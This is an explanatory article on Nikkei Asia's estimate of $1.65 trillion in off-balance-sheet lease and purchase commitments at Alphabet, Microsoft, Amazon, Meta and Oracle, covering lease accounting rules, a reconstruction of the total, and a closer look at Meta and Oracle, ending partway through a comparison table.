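# Nikkei Asia's estimate of $1.65 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI commitments at five US technology companies

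## How a signed commitment stays off a balance sheet

On 21 July 2026, Nikkei Asia estimated that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had $1.65 trillion of "hidden debt", eight times as much as four years before. In *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*, Yamada (2026) linked the growth to spending on artificial intelligence (AI) and noted that the total exceeded the roughly $1.35 trillion of debt on the companies' balance sheets.

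Nikkei uses the phrase "hidden debt" for off-balance-sheet commitments, the more neutral name for contractual promises to pay in future that accounting rules do not yet treat as liabilities. The five companies, which investors call hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centers, have signed leases on buildings that landlords have not yet handed over and ordered chips, servers and other goods that suppliers have not yet delivered. Yamada acknowledges that leaving such contracts off the balance sheet is legitimate. The same rules apply to a supermarket chain that leases a shop still under construction.

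### Balance sheets, borrowings and notes

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes on one day, usually the last day of a quarter. Whatever remains after subtracting the debts belongs to the owners and is called shareholders' equity. Assets therefore always equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) states in its *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007). If a company borrows $1 billion and buys a building with it, its assets and liabilities both rise by $1 billion, and its equity doesn't change.

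A company's total liabilities include far more than loans. The SEC's list also includes rent, supplier bills, wages, cleanup costs, taxes, and goods or services owed to customers. If a customer pays $100 million in advance for a year of cloud computing, the cloud company records a $100 million liability called deferred revenue. It reduces that liability as it provides the service, with no lender to repay and no interest to pay.

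Borrowings are a narrower category than total liabilities: bonds, loans and commercial paper (short-term notes that companies sell to investors), where the company has received cash and must pay it back. Deloitte's *2.3 Instruments*, part of the accounting firm's guide to debt, has a similar scope, covering loans, bonds, notes and similar obligations to pay money on demand or on fixed dates. Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, found about $430 billion of borrowings in the five companies' filings, less than a third of the $1.35 trillion that Nikkei gave as recorded debt. The larger figure must include other things the companies owe. Nikkei's loose use of "debt" is common, though. The SEC's guide for beginners calculates a "debt-to-equity" ratio by dividing total liabilities by equity.

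The notes to the accounts follow the balance sheet. The *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2021), published by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the US accounting rules, describes notes as amplifying or complementing the items in the statements. A company uses them to explain its accounting policies, break down its totals and describe obligations that it has not recorded. For instance, Alphabet wrote in a note for the third quarter of 2025 that it had signed leases, mainly for data centers, with $42.6 billion of future payments and that these had not yet commenced, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. The $42.6 billion was publicly disclosed, but it was not included in Alphabet's liability totals or in the ratios that investors compute from them.

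An item goes on the balance sheet, rather than only into the notes, if the company has a present obligation. For the FASB, a liability must exist on the date of the accounts, even if the payment falls years later. Planning to buy something is not enough, and in its discussion of business risks the board holds that a company has no present obligation "even if it is virtually certain that an obligating event will occur". The event that creates the obligation is the handover of the asset for a lease and, roughly, delivery for a purchase.

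### Leases: the liability starts at handover

The FASB issued the current US lease standard, ASC 842, in February 2016, according to the accounting firm BDO's guide *Accounting for Leases Under ASC 842*. Under the older rules, tenants could keep operating leases off their balance sheets for the full length of the lease. Critics objected to this for years, and EY (2017) describes the new standard as the FASB's response. Tenants now record nearly all leases longer than twelve months, but they still don't have to record a lease between signing it and getting access to the property.

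Deloitte's *8.4 Recognition and Measurement*, which reproduces the standard with commentary, distinguishes a lease's inception from its commencement. Inception is the day the parties agree terms and the contract creates enforceable rights and obligations. Commencement is the day the landlord makes the asset available for the tenant to use. Before commencement, the tenant records nothing on its balance sheet, but discloses the lease in the notes if the rights and obligations are significant. At commencement, it records a lease liability equal to the present value of the unpaid lease payments (what they are worth today, after discounting for time). It also records its right to use the property as an asset of about the same size, calculated as the liability plus prepaid rent and direct costs, minus any incentives from the landlord.

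A lease commences when the landlord makes the property available to the tenant, even if rent is not yet due and the tenant has not opened for business. Deloitte gives the example of a retailer whose ten-year contract names 30 June as the start date. The landlord lets the retailer in on 1 March to fit out the shop, so for accounting purposes the lease commences on 1 March. Some press summaries get this slightly wrong. Yamada describes the data centers whose leases are off the balance sheet as "not yet operational", but a company that receives an empty hall in January and spends six months filling it with servers should record the liability in January. If one agreement covers several buildings, each can have its own commencement date, so a company may record the liability for a large campus in stages.

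A tenant does not record the liability before the handover because, as EY (2024) explains, its financial obligation is a payment for the right to use the asset, and it does not have that right until commencement. David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at the rating agency Moody's, similarly told Fortune that the hyperscalers had not yet received the services that would trigger the liability, "but they will".

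A lease is binding once signed, so a tenant that has promised 15 years of rent can't back out just because the building is unfinished. The best defense of not recording the lease at signing is that the landlord is bound too. The tenant would have to add a large liability and an equally large asset, the right to use a building that may not exist yet. It is debatable whether that would tell investors more than a note does. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares the commitment to a family's agreement to rent a vacation house for the next five summers. The family would not list the rent beside its mortgage, and a bank would not weigh the two in the same way. The comparison is fair for the accounting but not for the scale, since a family's summer rent is seldom larger than its mortgage.

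There are exceptions. According to Deloitte's *Disclosure*, a future tenant that is heavily involved in building or designing the property may have to record the asset during construction. Accountants then test the deal as if the tenant had sold the building and rented it back. The rent can also come to exceed any benefit the tenant expects before the lease has even begun. For that case, the FASB referred companies to its separate rules on contingencies but did not settle when those rules would require a liability, and Deloitte advises consulting an accountant.

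### One lease, three numbers

For example, a company might sign a data center lease at the start of 2026 for a building that the landlord will hand over at the start of 2029. The company would pay $1 billion in rent at the end of each year for 15 years.

The company reports $15 billion of future payments (15 times $1 billion) in a note to its 2026 accounts, but its balance sheet does not change.

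At the start of 2029 it must record the present value. With a discount rate of 5%, the first payment, a year away, is worth $1 billion ÷ 1.05, or $952 million. The last, 15 years away, is worth $1 billion ÷ 1.05¹⁵, or $481 million. The sum of all 15 has a short formula:

$1 billion × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $10.4 billion

Signing comes three years before handover, so the payments' value at signing is their value at handover divided by 1.05³, or about $9.0 billion. After handover, the liability works much like a mortgage. In 2029, interest adds about $0.5 billion and the first payment subtracts $1 billion, leaving $9.9 billion.

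| Date | Rent still to pay | Present value at 5% | Liability on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026, signing | $15.0 billion | $9.0 billion | None |
| Start of 2029, handover | $15.0 billion | $10.4 billion | $10.4 billion |
| End of 2029, after the first payment | $14.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| End of 2033, after the fifth payment | $10.0 billion | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
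| End of 2038, after the tenth payment | $5.0 billion | $4.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| End of 2043, after the last payment | None | None | None |

So the same contract is a $15 billion, a $10.4 billion or a $9.0 billion commitment, depending on who is counting and when. If the company had instead borrowed $10.4 billion at 5% and repaid it in 15 equal annual installments, it would also have paid about $1 billion a year, or $15 billion in all. But its balance sheet would have shown a debt of $10.4 billion at the start, because borrowers don't record future interest as a liability. Adding the $15 billion from a lease note to the $10.4 billion from a loan therefore combines a figure that includes future interest with one that excludes it.

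Readers of the 2026 accounts also can't know the exact 2029 liability, because the tenant doesn't set the discount rate until the lease commences. It uses the rate built into the lease if it can readily work that out, and otherwise the rate at which it could borrow. At 7%, the liability in the example would be $9.1 billion.

### Purchases: no liability before delivery

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy chips, servers, power, buildings or services that the supplier has not yet delivered. Accountants class it as an executory contract. Deloitte's *2.2 Scope* cites one definition of this as a contract where neither side has performed, or both have performed to an equal extent. The buyer owes no money until the supplier delivers.

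A company that signs a service contract records a liability as the vendor does the work, not when it signs. In Deloitte's example, a bottle maker hires a vendor to build an inventory system over 18 months for $1.5 million, paid in quarterly installments of $250,000 for completed work. The contract commits the bottle maker to the full amount unless the vendor breaches it. Partway through, the bottle maker concludes that the system will never work as intended and sends a notice of breach, and the vendor stops work. The bottle maker pays for the services received by then. It records no liability for the remaining work, although it must consider separately whether a dispute could cost it money.

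A firm order is still binding. To count as a firm purchase commitment under the US rules, a contract must fix the significant terms, including price and timing, and must make backing out so costly that the buyer will probably go through with the purchase. A take-or-pay term can do this by requiring the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it uses less.

If prices fall sharply before delivery, a company might be committed to paying $10 billion for servers that it could now buy for $6 billion. The FASB accepts in principle that a contract to pay more than an asset is worth may create a liability before delivery. In practice, Deloitte reports, based on comments by SEC staff, that companies generally may not record such a loss unless a specific rule covers it. There is a rule for inventory, but chips that a company plans to run in its own data centers are normally equipment. A drop in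 chip prices could therefore leave a company committed to overpaying for some time before any loss appeared in its accounts.

Purchases also come onto the balance sheet differently from leases. Fortune (2026) noted in July that much of the "hidden debt" will become official once data centers start operating. That is about right for leases, because the handover creates a liability that lasts for the whole term. When servers arrive, the buyer records the equipment and a liability to the supplier, which ends when the buyer pays the bill, perhaps within weeks. After that, the company has less cash, or still owes what it borrowed to cover the payment. Electricity under a long contract adds even less to the balance sheet, since the buyer takes it and pays for it month by month.

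A contract to rent computing power can be a lease or a service contract. It is a lease if the customer has the use of identified machines, gets substantially all of their economic benefit, and decides how and for what purpose they run. The customer then records a liability when the lease commences. If the provider can use any machines it chooses, the customer is probably buying a service, and payments for the remaining years of the contract may never appear as a liability.

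Disclosure in the notes is less uniform for purchases. According to Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, a buyer must disclose an unrecorded purchase obligation in detail if the contract is essentially noncancelable, has more than a year to run, and was negotiated as part of financing the facilities that will supply the goods. The buyer then gives the total fixed amount and, where it can, the amount for each of the next five years. It may also give the present value. SEC rules also require companies to discuss their commitments in the management commentary that accompanies the accounts, and those rules can cover more commitments. A company may therefore report one figure for purchase obligations in its notes and another in the commentary, so analysts can reach different totals.

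### Why AI data centers produce so many of these contracts

A few months may pass between signing a shop lease and taking over the space, but a large data center can take years to build. A company that wants one in 2029 has to commit well before then, because the developer won't start without a tenant. Chips and electricity are also scarce, so buyers reserve chips before they are made and sign for power before the plant or the grid connection exists. These early commitments lengthen the time a binding promise stays in the notes.

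The other reason is cash. Yamada describes deals in which an operator provides the land, building and power facilities and the technology company rents them for the long term, which keeps its initial costs down. In the worked example, the tenant pays no rent until the end of 2029, almost four years after signing. The delay helps companies that are investing more than usual. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reports that they were already selling more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025.

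A special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that exists to own an asset and borrow against it, often pays for the building in the meantime. City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* describes how an SPV raises the debt, builds the data center and leases it to the technology company, as in Meta's Louisiana project. Under US consolidation rules, the technology company must put the SPV's debt on its own balance sheet if the company both directs the activities that matter most to the SPV's results and stands to bear losses or collect gains that could be significant to the SPV.

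Otherwise the debt stays with the vehicle and the tenant accounts only for its lease. Morgan Stanley researchers explain, in a passage that Axios reprinted, that developers and suppliers can borrow against the long leases and purchase commitments of hyperscalers with good credit ratings to build capacity before the hyperscalers pay anything or record a liability. The borrowing can start years before the lease does, and it stays on another company's books even though the lenders are relying on the tenant's rent.

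## What Nikkei Asia counted and how the total can be rebuilt

### What the article reported

Kohei Yamada's article came out the day before four of the five companies were due to begin publishing their second-quarter results. Nikkei reviewed "recent financial statements and other materials" for all five, and Yamada warned that the totals might rise once the new results were out.

The article gave few figures beyond its totals of $1.65 trillion off the balance sheets and $1.35 trillion on them. The first total is 122% of the second, a percentage that also appears in the subtitle of Tom's Hardware's *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims*. Yamada put Meta's "hidden debt" at about $420 billion, nearly three times its recorded debt, and Oracle's at $273.3 billion at the end of May, more than 30 times its level four years earlier.

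Yamada also said that the data "includes some estimates". Nikkei has not published its full method. Leung, who paid to read the whole article, could say only that Nikkei "appears to have added" two broad categories of contract.

Much of the article concerned what might go wrong. Yamada thought retail investors could miss risks that companies disclose only in the notes. A Chinese summary, 金融界's *AI热潮推高谷歌、微软等美国五大科技巨头隐性债务，总规模达1.65万亿美元* (2026), covers Nikkei's other warnings. The companies were investing more than they earned and selling bonds and new shares to make up the difference. Institutional investors were also adding money, which Nikkei took as a sign of overheating. In March, economists at the BIS had used the term "shadow borrowing" for raising money from such investors without adding to recorded debt. They feared that stalled data center projects could unsettle markets generally. If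 demand for AI disappoints, the data centers could also lose value just as the commitments reach the balance sheets. Demand is hard to judge because the chip maker Nvidia and the technology companies invest in AI firms and data center operators, which spend the money on Nvidia's chips and the technology companies' cloud services.

Nikkei also quoted an executive at a Japanese audit firm who saw growing concern that the companies' real burden was far larger than their balance sheets showed. The Global Times report *不透明融资增加，美五大科技巨头“隐性债务”达1.65万亿美元* (倪, 2026) includes the quotation and mentions Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after keeping debts off its books. Both that report and Tom's Hardware say the technology companies' case is different from Enron's, and Tom's Hardware notes that they are not committing fraud.

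All five companies declined to comment on the commitments, according to a Thai summary by bangkokbiznews (2026). Nikkei reported the industry's main defense, that future revenue will cover the payments. At the end of March, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had a combined backlog of about $1.45 trillion in signed customer contracts whose revenue they had not yet earned. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said the company's investments were "not speculative".

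### Rebuilding the $1.65 trillion

The companies publish the component figures, so outsiders can try to rebuild the total. Leung did so two days after the article appeared, writing for Finterm, a vendor of financial data. The numbers came from Finterm's own software, which gives the company a commercial interest in the exercise, but most of the current figures are easy to check.

Leung first added up the payments that the five companies had promised under leases that had not yet started, which came to $821.4 billion. Leung then added up their contracts to buy or build infrastructure, equipment, computing capacity, energy, inventory, content and other goods and services, which came to $829.2 billion. The two amounts add up to about $1.65 trillion, matching Nikkei's figure.

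| Company | Leases not yet commenced | Purchase and construction commitments | Total | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $182.9 billion | $237.7 billion | $420.6 billion | March 2026 |
| Alphabet | $75.6 billion | $332.4 billion | $408.0 billion | March 2026 |
| Microsoft | $196.6 billion | $142.1 billion | $338.7 billion | March 2026 (leases), June 2025 (purchases) |
| Oracle | About $260 billion | About $13 billion | $273.3 billion | May 2026 |
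| Amazon | $106.4 billion | $103.8 billion | $210.1 billion | March 2026 |
| All five | $821.4 billion | $829.2 billion | $1,650.7 billion | Mixed |

The Alphabet and Meta rows come directly from company filings. Alphabet (2026) reported both its figures in its first-quarter accounts. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note for the same quarter, gives $182.88 billion of leases and $237.67 billion of non-cancelable commitments. These total $420.55 billion, in line with Nikkei's "about $420 billion".

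The Microsoft and Amazon figures appear in Real Investment Advice's *Hidden Debt* (2026), in which the Houston investment adviser rebuilt the count and reached almost the same total. The adviser says all its data come from SEC filings, but its entries for Meta and Oracle repeat Nikkei's figures, so it independently confirms the figures for only the other three companies. An older filing makes the Amazon figures more credible. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Amazon's accounts for the end of 2025, lists $96.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $84.8 billion of unconditional purchase obligations. Increases to $106.4 billion and $103.8 billion by March would fit the trend.

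Subtracting the other four companies' figures from Leung's two subtotals leaves about $260 billion of leases and $13 billion of purchases for Oracle, which matches the $273.3 billion total that Nikkei published for the company. The figures for Meta, Oracle and the grand total all agree, so there is little doubt that Nikkei added these two categories together.

Moody's separately counted $662 billion of leases not yet commenced at the same five companies at the end of 2025, Fortune reported in February. Leung's $821.4 billion for the lease half of the total is 24% higher, but it is three to five months more recent.

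The match also shows what Nikkei left out. Leases and purchases account for the whole $1.65 trillion, so it can't include the debt of the joint ventures or SPVs that borrow to build data centers, although Real Investment Advice lists these vehicles as a source of the total alongside leases and chip contracts. The count includes only the rent that a company has promised to pay such a vehicle under a lease that has not started. The adviser also writes that Alphabet's $408 billion includes roughly $30 billion of equity derivatives, a conditional promise to fund another company. But Alphabet lists that promise separately from the $332.4 billion, and the total adds up without it. Meta may have to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity if the provider can't sell it to other customers. Including that would have brought Meta to $435 billion, well above Nikkei's figure.

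Leung also says in Nikkei's favor that the $1.65 trillion excludes spending that is only planned. If a company says it hopes to invest another $100 billion, that money is not in the total. But the contracts vary in how firmly they bind the buyer. Some allow cancellation for a fee, and some payments depend on delivery or construction milestones.

### Where the inputs don't match each other

The arithmetic is sound, but the companies define purchase commitments differently. Alphabet's filing gives two figures. The notes give $232.7 billion, which covers fixed or minimum payments under contracts with more than a year left to run. The management commentary gives $332.4 billion, which also includes shorter commitments and open purchase orders. The reconstruction reaches $1.65 trillion only with the larger figure. With the smaller one, the five-company total would be about $1.55 trillion, or $100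 billion less.

Amazon, by contrast, excludes open orders that support normal operations and that it can generally cancel. This may partly explain why its total is the smallest of the five.

Microsoft's row has a different problem, which Leung identified. It adds leases as of March 2026 to purchase and construction commitments as of June 2025. Microsoft's leases not yet commenced more than doubled between those two dates, from $92.7 billion to $196.6 billion. If its purchase commitments also grew, Nikkei's total was too low when it was published. The June 2025 figure may be one of the "estimates" that Yamada mentioned, since the other inputs seem to come from current filings without adjustment.

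The count was soon out of date. Microsoft's next annual filing listed $329.1 billion in leases not yet commenced, according to BTW Media. That change alone would raise the five-company total to about $1.78 trillion. Leung's own total rose to $2.14 trillion after Alphabet's next filing.

### The eightfold rise

Leung applied the same two categories to the companies' accounts for fiscal 2022 and got $206.3 billion:

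$1,650.7 billion ÷ $206.3 billion ≈ 8.0

So "eightfold" is right if one accepts the categories. The 2022 baseline relies only on Leung's work, because Real Investment Advice did not rebuild that year's figure. Still, the wrong categories would be unlikely to reproduce both Nikkei's ratio and its total.

"Four years" is less precise, because fiscal 2022 ended in May for Oracle, in June for Microsoft and in December for the other three. If Leung used year-end figures, the rise at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta took only three and a quarter years. Some versions of the article's opening give the period as approximate. MacroBusiness' *AI CDO anyone?* (2026) quotes it as "roughly four years", and Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants* has "around four years".

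Oracle's commitments grew fastest by far, rising more than 30 times to $273.3 billion from $9 billion at most. The other four companies' commitments still rose sevenfold, from about $197 billion to $1,377 billion, so Oracle's growth does not explain the eightfold increase in the total.

The companies' annual payments may rise less than the eightfold increase in the total suggests, because the earlier and later totals both include every future payment. A 20-year lease therefore counts for twice as much as a 10-year lease on the same building at the same rent. Meta's uncommenced leases run for up to 30 years. If leases have become longer since 2022, part of the growth is extra years of rent on each building.

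### The $1.35 trillion comparison

The debt figure in Nikkei's headline comparison is weaker than the commitments figure. Leung added up the total liabilities on the five balance sheets and got $1.3500 trillion, which matches Nikkei's figure, so Nikkei almost certainly counted everything the companies owed as "debt". Their borrowings were $430.0 billion, and the other $920 billion was mostly liabilities that large companies take on in the ordinary course of business.

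Nikkei's "actual debt" includes liabilities other than borrowing. For Alphabet at the end of March, it included $79.1 billion of outstanding notes, $15.6 billion in fines and legal settlements (mainly European Commission fines), $12.9 billion owed for property and equipment it had already bought, and $9.8 billion of deferred revenue. Servers that Alphabet has received but not yet paid for therefore count as actual debt, while servers still on order count as "hidden debt".

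The same mistake affects the figures for single companies. If $420 billion was "nearly triple" Meta's recorded debt, that debt must have been a little over $140 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that Meta had $140 billion of debt on its balance sheet, and Real Investment Advice repeated the number. But the adviser's own ratios are inconsistent with it. It puts Meta's debt at 0.36 times its equity, and at 2.08 times once the off-balance-sheet commitments are added. The $420 billion must therefore equal 1.72 times Meta's equity, which puts equity at about $244 billion and debt at about $88 billion. On that basis, Meta's commitments were nearly five times its debt.

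Correcting the error makes the headline more alarming. Against borrowings alone, the five companies' commitments were far more than 122%:

$1,650.7 billion ÷ $430.0 billion ≈ 3.8

Replacing 122% with 380% corrects the figure for borrowings but is not enough, because the new ratio still compares money the companies have already received with goods and buildings they have not.

The undiscounted rent also includes interest, which the $430 billion leaves out. Much of that rent is due years from now. In Amazon's table for the end of 2025, 64% of the payments on leases not yet commenced fall after 2030. Amazon's table treats interest more consistently than Nikkei did, because it also includes future interest in long-term debt, which it shows as $108.2 billion.

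In the worked example of a 15-year lease, the present value at signing was 60% of the total rent. If the same proportion held for all $821.4 billion of leases, their present value would be about $490 billion. That is somewhat more than the companies' borrowings, while the undiscounted total is almost twice those borrowings. The true proportion is unknown because the leases start at different times and run from about a year to 30 years.

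Morgan Stanley later compared about $3 trillion of commitments at seven companies with the $770 billion of debt and lease obligations on their balance sheets, Axios reported. This measure is better because it excludes the fines and deferred revenue, though it still compares future purchases with money already borrowed.

Few of the outlets that picked up Nikkei's story questioned the comparison. Telecompaper called the $1.35 trillion "combined reported debt". A Fortune headline on Ma (2026), *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever*, went further and called the $1.65 trillion "hidden borrowing", although most of that amount involves no loan to the five companies.

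Nikkei had also published a $1.35 trillion figure in October 2025, which could be confused with this one. According to Notebookcheck's *Debt of major tech companies hits $1.35 trillion*, that figure was the interest-bearing debt of the world's 1,300 largest technology companies, based on data from QUICK FactSet. The two figures are equal by coincidence. If anything, the older one supports Leung's reading, because five companies are unlikely to have had as much interest-bearing debt in mid-2026 as 1,300 companies had together less than a year before.

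### How much of the total is for AI

Yamada attributes the growth to AI, and the main categories make that plausible. But Nikkei counted contracts by their accounting treatment, regardless of what the companies were buying, and there is no published split between AI and other commitments.

Some of the money clearly has little to do with AI. Meta's purchase commitments include consumer hardware for Reality Labs, its division for headsets and smart glasses. Alphabet's include content licenses, which *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts, put at $7.7 billion, or about 2% of the $332.4 billion that Alphabet reported a quarter later. Amazon is harder to judge. *Leases* (2026), a note in its March filing, shows that it rents warehouses, offices, shops, aircraft and vehicles as well as data centers, and any of these could be among its leases not yet commenced.

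The leases at the other four companies, which total about $715 billion or 43% of Nikkei's figure, are a better guide to how much of the total is for computing infrastructure. Meta says its leases are for data centers, colocation space (rented room in shared data centers) and network infrastructure. Alphabet's and Microsoft's are primarily for data centers, and Yamada connects Oracle's with Stargate, the company's project with OpenAI. Meta's purchase commitments are mostly for outside cloud capacity, servers, networks and data centers, and Alphabet's are mainly for technical infrastructure and inventory. Computing infrastructure therefore probably makes up well over half of the $1.65 trillion.

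Even so, a data center isn't necessarily used for AI. The same building can run search, video, advertising and ordinary business software, and a company can move servers from one use to another. Energy contracts are also hard to attribute to AI, because the power supplies the servers whatever they are running.

AI's share of the total can also be estimated from the growth since 2022. Fiscal 2022 ended before or just after the release of ChatGPT, so the $206 billion from that year roughly shows what the companies had committed to before the AI boom. If commitments would have stayed at that level without the boom, it accounts for the other seven-eighths of the total, or about $1.44 trillion. That is probably too high, because the companies' cloud businesses were already growing and would have needed more buildings and servers anyway.

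Nikkei's total also omits some spending on AI. Meta has agreements lasting up to 25 years to buy clean and renewable energy without a fixed or minimum volume, and it gives no dollar figure for them. Alphabet likewise excludes power contracts that have no minimum. Both companies will pay for the electricity they take, and more computing will mean larger bills.

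## Meta and Oracle

Meta had the largest commitments of the five companies in Nikkei's count, at about $420 billion. Oracle's, at $273.3 billion, had grown fastest. Leases that have not yet begun make up 43% of Meta's total and about 95% of Oracle's. Meta wants the capacity mainly for its own apps and AI models, while Oracle rents its new capacity to other companies.

### Meta's growth since 2022

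Nikkei's four-year comparison doesn't show how recent Meta's growth is. OpenCapital's *Other Contractual Commitments*, a series on a financial data site, puts Meta's purchase commitments at $22.4 billion in September 2022, only $28.0 billion in June 2025, and $81.2 billion in September 2025. The site labels the series "thereafter", so it may leave out the payments due soonest, and the true 2022 level could be somewhat higher.

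Meta's lease commitments jumped slightly later, in the last quarter of 2025. OpenCapital puts the company's leases that had not yet started at $52.6 billion in June and $58.1 billion in September. By the end of the year they had reached $103.8 billion, according to the annual filing reproduced by edgar.tools. Leases that had already started then required about $35 billion in future payments, before discounting, or about a third as much.

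The two series totaled roughly $80 billion in June 2025. The total was $420 billion, the figure in Nikkei's count, in March 2026 and $810 billion in September 2026.

| End of quarter | Leases not yet commenced | Purchase commitments | Of which due in the rest of 2026 | Due in 2027 | Due later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $182.9 billion | $237.7 billion | $42.3 billion | $47.7 billion | $147.8 billion |
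| June 2026 | $279.0 billion | $349.3 billion | $53.5 billion | $81.7 billion | $214.1 billion |
| September 2026 | $355.7 billion | $454.5 billion | $45.9 billion | $121.4 billion | $287.3 billion |

The March row comes from Meta's filing. The June figures come from Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*, and the September figures come from *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an investment-site post reviewing the latest filings.

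Some reports give a much higher lease figure for June. 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, puts Meta's leases not yet commenced at $347 billion "as of June". But BTW Media found that the filing lists $278.99 billion of leases at 30 June and, separately, about $68 billion of further data center leases that Meta signed in July. These total about $347 billion, so the Journal almost certainly added them. The figure for the end of June is $279 billion, which also fits the 27.5% growth to September that Sean (2026) calculated in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*. Starting from $347 billion, the growth would have been only 2.5%.

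The July leases, none of which start before 2027, also account for $68 billion of the $76.7 billion increase in Meta's total between June and September. Other new leases, minus any that started and moved onto the balance sheet, added about $9 billion. Because Meta's total jumps when it signs a few very large deals, one quarter's growth rate is a poor guide to the next.

### What Meta has promised to pay for, and when

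Meta's data center leases include Hyperion, the large project in Louisiana, and its latest filing adds energy-related infrastructure to the leased assets. The leases start between late 2026 and 2036. Their terms vary widely, but the July leases all run for 18 to 20 years. If the rent is spread evenly, those leases alone will cost Meta $3.4 billion to $3.8 billion a year.

Growth in the dollar total doesn't necessarily mean equal growth in computing power. BTW Media points out that Meta doesn't disclose how many megawatts or chips the leases cover. The company may have reserved more capacity, but it may also have accepted higher prices or longer terms, or leased buildings that it would once have built itself.

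Purchase commitments, mostly for outside cloud capacity and hardware, make up more than half of Meta's total and fall due sooner than the leases. At the end of September, Meta was due to pay suppliers $167.3 billion by the end of 2027 if they delivered on time. That was 37% of its purchase commitments. The amount due in 2027 had risen two and a half times since March, faster than the total.

These payments are large relative to Meta's cash flow. Meta (2026) reported $32.2 billion of cash from operations for the first quarter, and Verdict gives $31.9 billion for the second. At that pace, Meta would generate about $128 billion a year, only slightly more than the $121.4 billion of purchases due in 2027.

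Still, it would be wrong to subtract Meta's commitments from its cash from operations. Cloud capacity that Meta buys as a service is an operating cost, so cash from operations is what remains after Meta pays for the capacity it already uses. Servers are capital expenditure, and much of the spending on them is already in the company's published plans. In July, Meta expected capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion for 2026 and had spent $50.9 billion of it, which left at least $79 billion for the second half. Some of the $53.5 billion of commitments due in that half must be part of this planned spending, so adding Meta's commitments to its spending forecast would count many servers twice.

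The payment dates beyond 2027 are unknown. MBI Deep Dives' *Big Tech Off-Balance Sheet Concerns* explains that SEC rules required a standard table of contractual obligations in every annual report until 2021. Meta has since replaced the table with a few sentences of text, which give two years of due dates for its purchases and none for leases that have yet to start. The newsletter's guess that a significant part of the commitments runs well into the 2030s seems reasonable for the leases but less certain for cloud contracts and hardware.

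At least one of the purchase contracts already affects Meta's balance sheet. A multi-year purchase agreement required Meta to set aside $5 billion of money market funds, which it can't use for anything else until it meets its obligations. The money still counts as Meta's asset, and the purchase it secures appears only in the notes to the financial statements.

### Oracle's leases and Stargate

Oracle's commitments grew even more suddenly. They were at most $9 billion in May 2022, and more than half of the increase since then came in a single quarter. *Oracle Lease Commits*, by the credit research firm CreditSights, puts the company's lease commitments at $100 billion at the end of August 2025 and $248 billion at the end of November. By May 2026 they had reached about $260 billion.

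According to the November filing, nearly all of these leases are for data centers and cloud capacity. TechRadar quotes terms of 15 to 19 years, starting between the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which began in December 2025, and fiscal 2028. Oracle's leases are therefore more alike than Meta's and start within a much shorter period.

Some of the leases have already started. The long-term part of the operating lease liabilities on Oracle's balance sheet rose from $11.5 billion to $26.6 billion in the year to May 2026, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). The remaining leases are due to begin between the second quarter of fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2029 (September 2026 to May 2029), according to Sean's report on the latest available filing, for the quarter to 31 August 2026. The end of that range is a year later than it was in November. New leases with later start dates or construction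 delays would explain the change, but the dates alone don't show which.

Oracle's lease total in August was probably not far higher than in May. Sean calculates that the five companies' latest figures add up to about $1,304 billion. Meta, Amazon and Alphabet account for $651 billion of that, leaving $653 billion for Microsoft and Oracle. Microsoft already had $329 billion in June and has added more since, so Oracle must have had less than $324 billion.

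Yamada linked these leases to Stargate, a project in which Oracle rents buildings, fills them with chips and sells the computing power to OpenAI. The timing supports this link. In June 2025, Oracle told investors about a cloud contract that would bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028. Over the following year, its backlog rose from $138 billion to $638 billion, and the sharp increase in leases came in the middle of that year.

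Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the $260 billion is for OpenAI, though. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, could not find the widely reported figure of $300 billion in backlog from OpenAI in Oracle's filings or in either company's statements. Oracle and OpenAI have jointly announced Stargate partnerships, but Oracle doesn't name the customers behind its backlog. The rule on naming large customers doesn't require it to, because the rule covers past revenue and no customer had yet reached 10% of that. Cape Fear Advisors considers the attribution to OpenAI reasonable but still an estimate. Probably "many" of the leases are for Stargate, but any percentage would be a guess.

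Oracle's purchase commitments, about $13 billion in the rebuilt count, look implausibly small beside its leases. CreditSights found $10 billion of new obligations to buy cloud capacity in the November filing, which would account for most of that amount. Even if the full $13 billion were for equipment, it would cover less than three months of capital expenditure at the fiscal 2026 rate of $55.7 billion a year. The count probably omits most of the hardware for Oracle's leased buildings.

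Customers will pay for part of that hardware. Oracle says that prepayments and customer-supplied equipment in its large AI contracts total $75 billion, which reduces the capital it has to raise. Even so, according to Cape Fear Advisors, management expected capital expenditure of about $70 billion in fiscal 2027, after deducting $20 billion to $25 billion of customer prepayments. Nikkei's total for Oracle is therefore mainly rent on empty buildings, which is only part of the cost of a data center.

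### Why a similar sum weighs more on Oracle

Meta's commitments in Nikkei's count were about one and a half times Oracle's. Its business is far larger.

| Measure | Meta | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments in Nikkei's count | $420.6 billion | $273.3 billion |
| Latest full-year revenue at the time | $201.0 billion | $67.4 billion |
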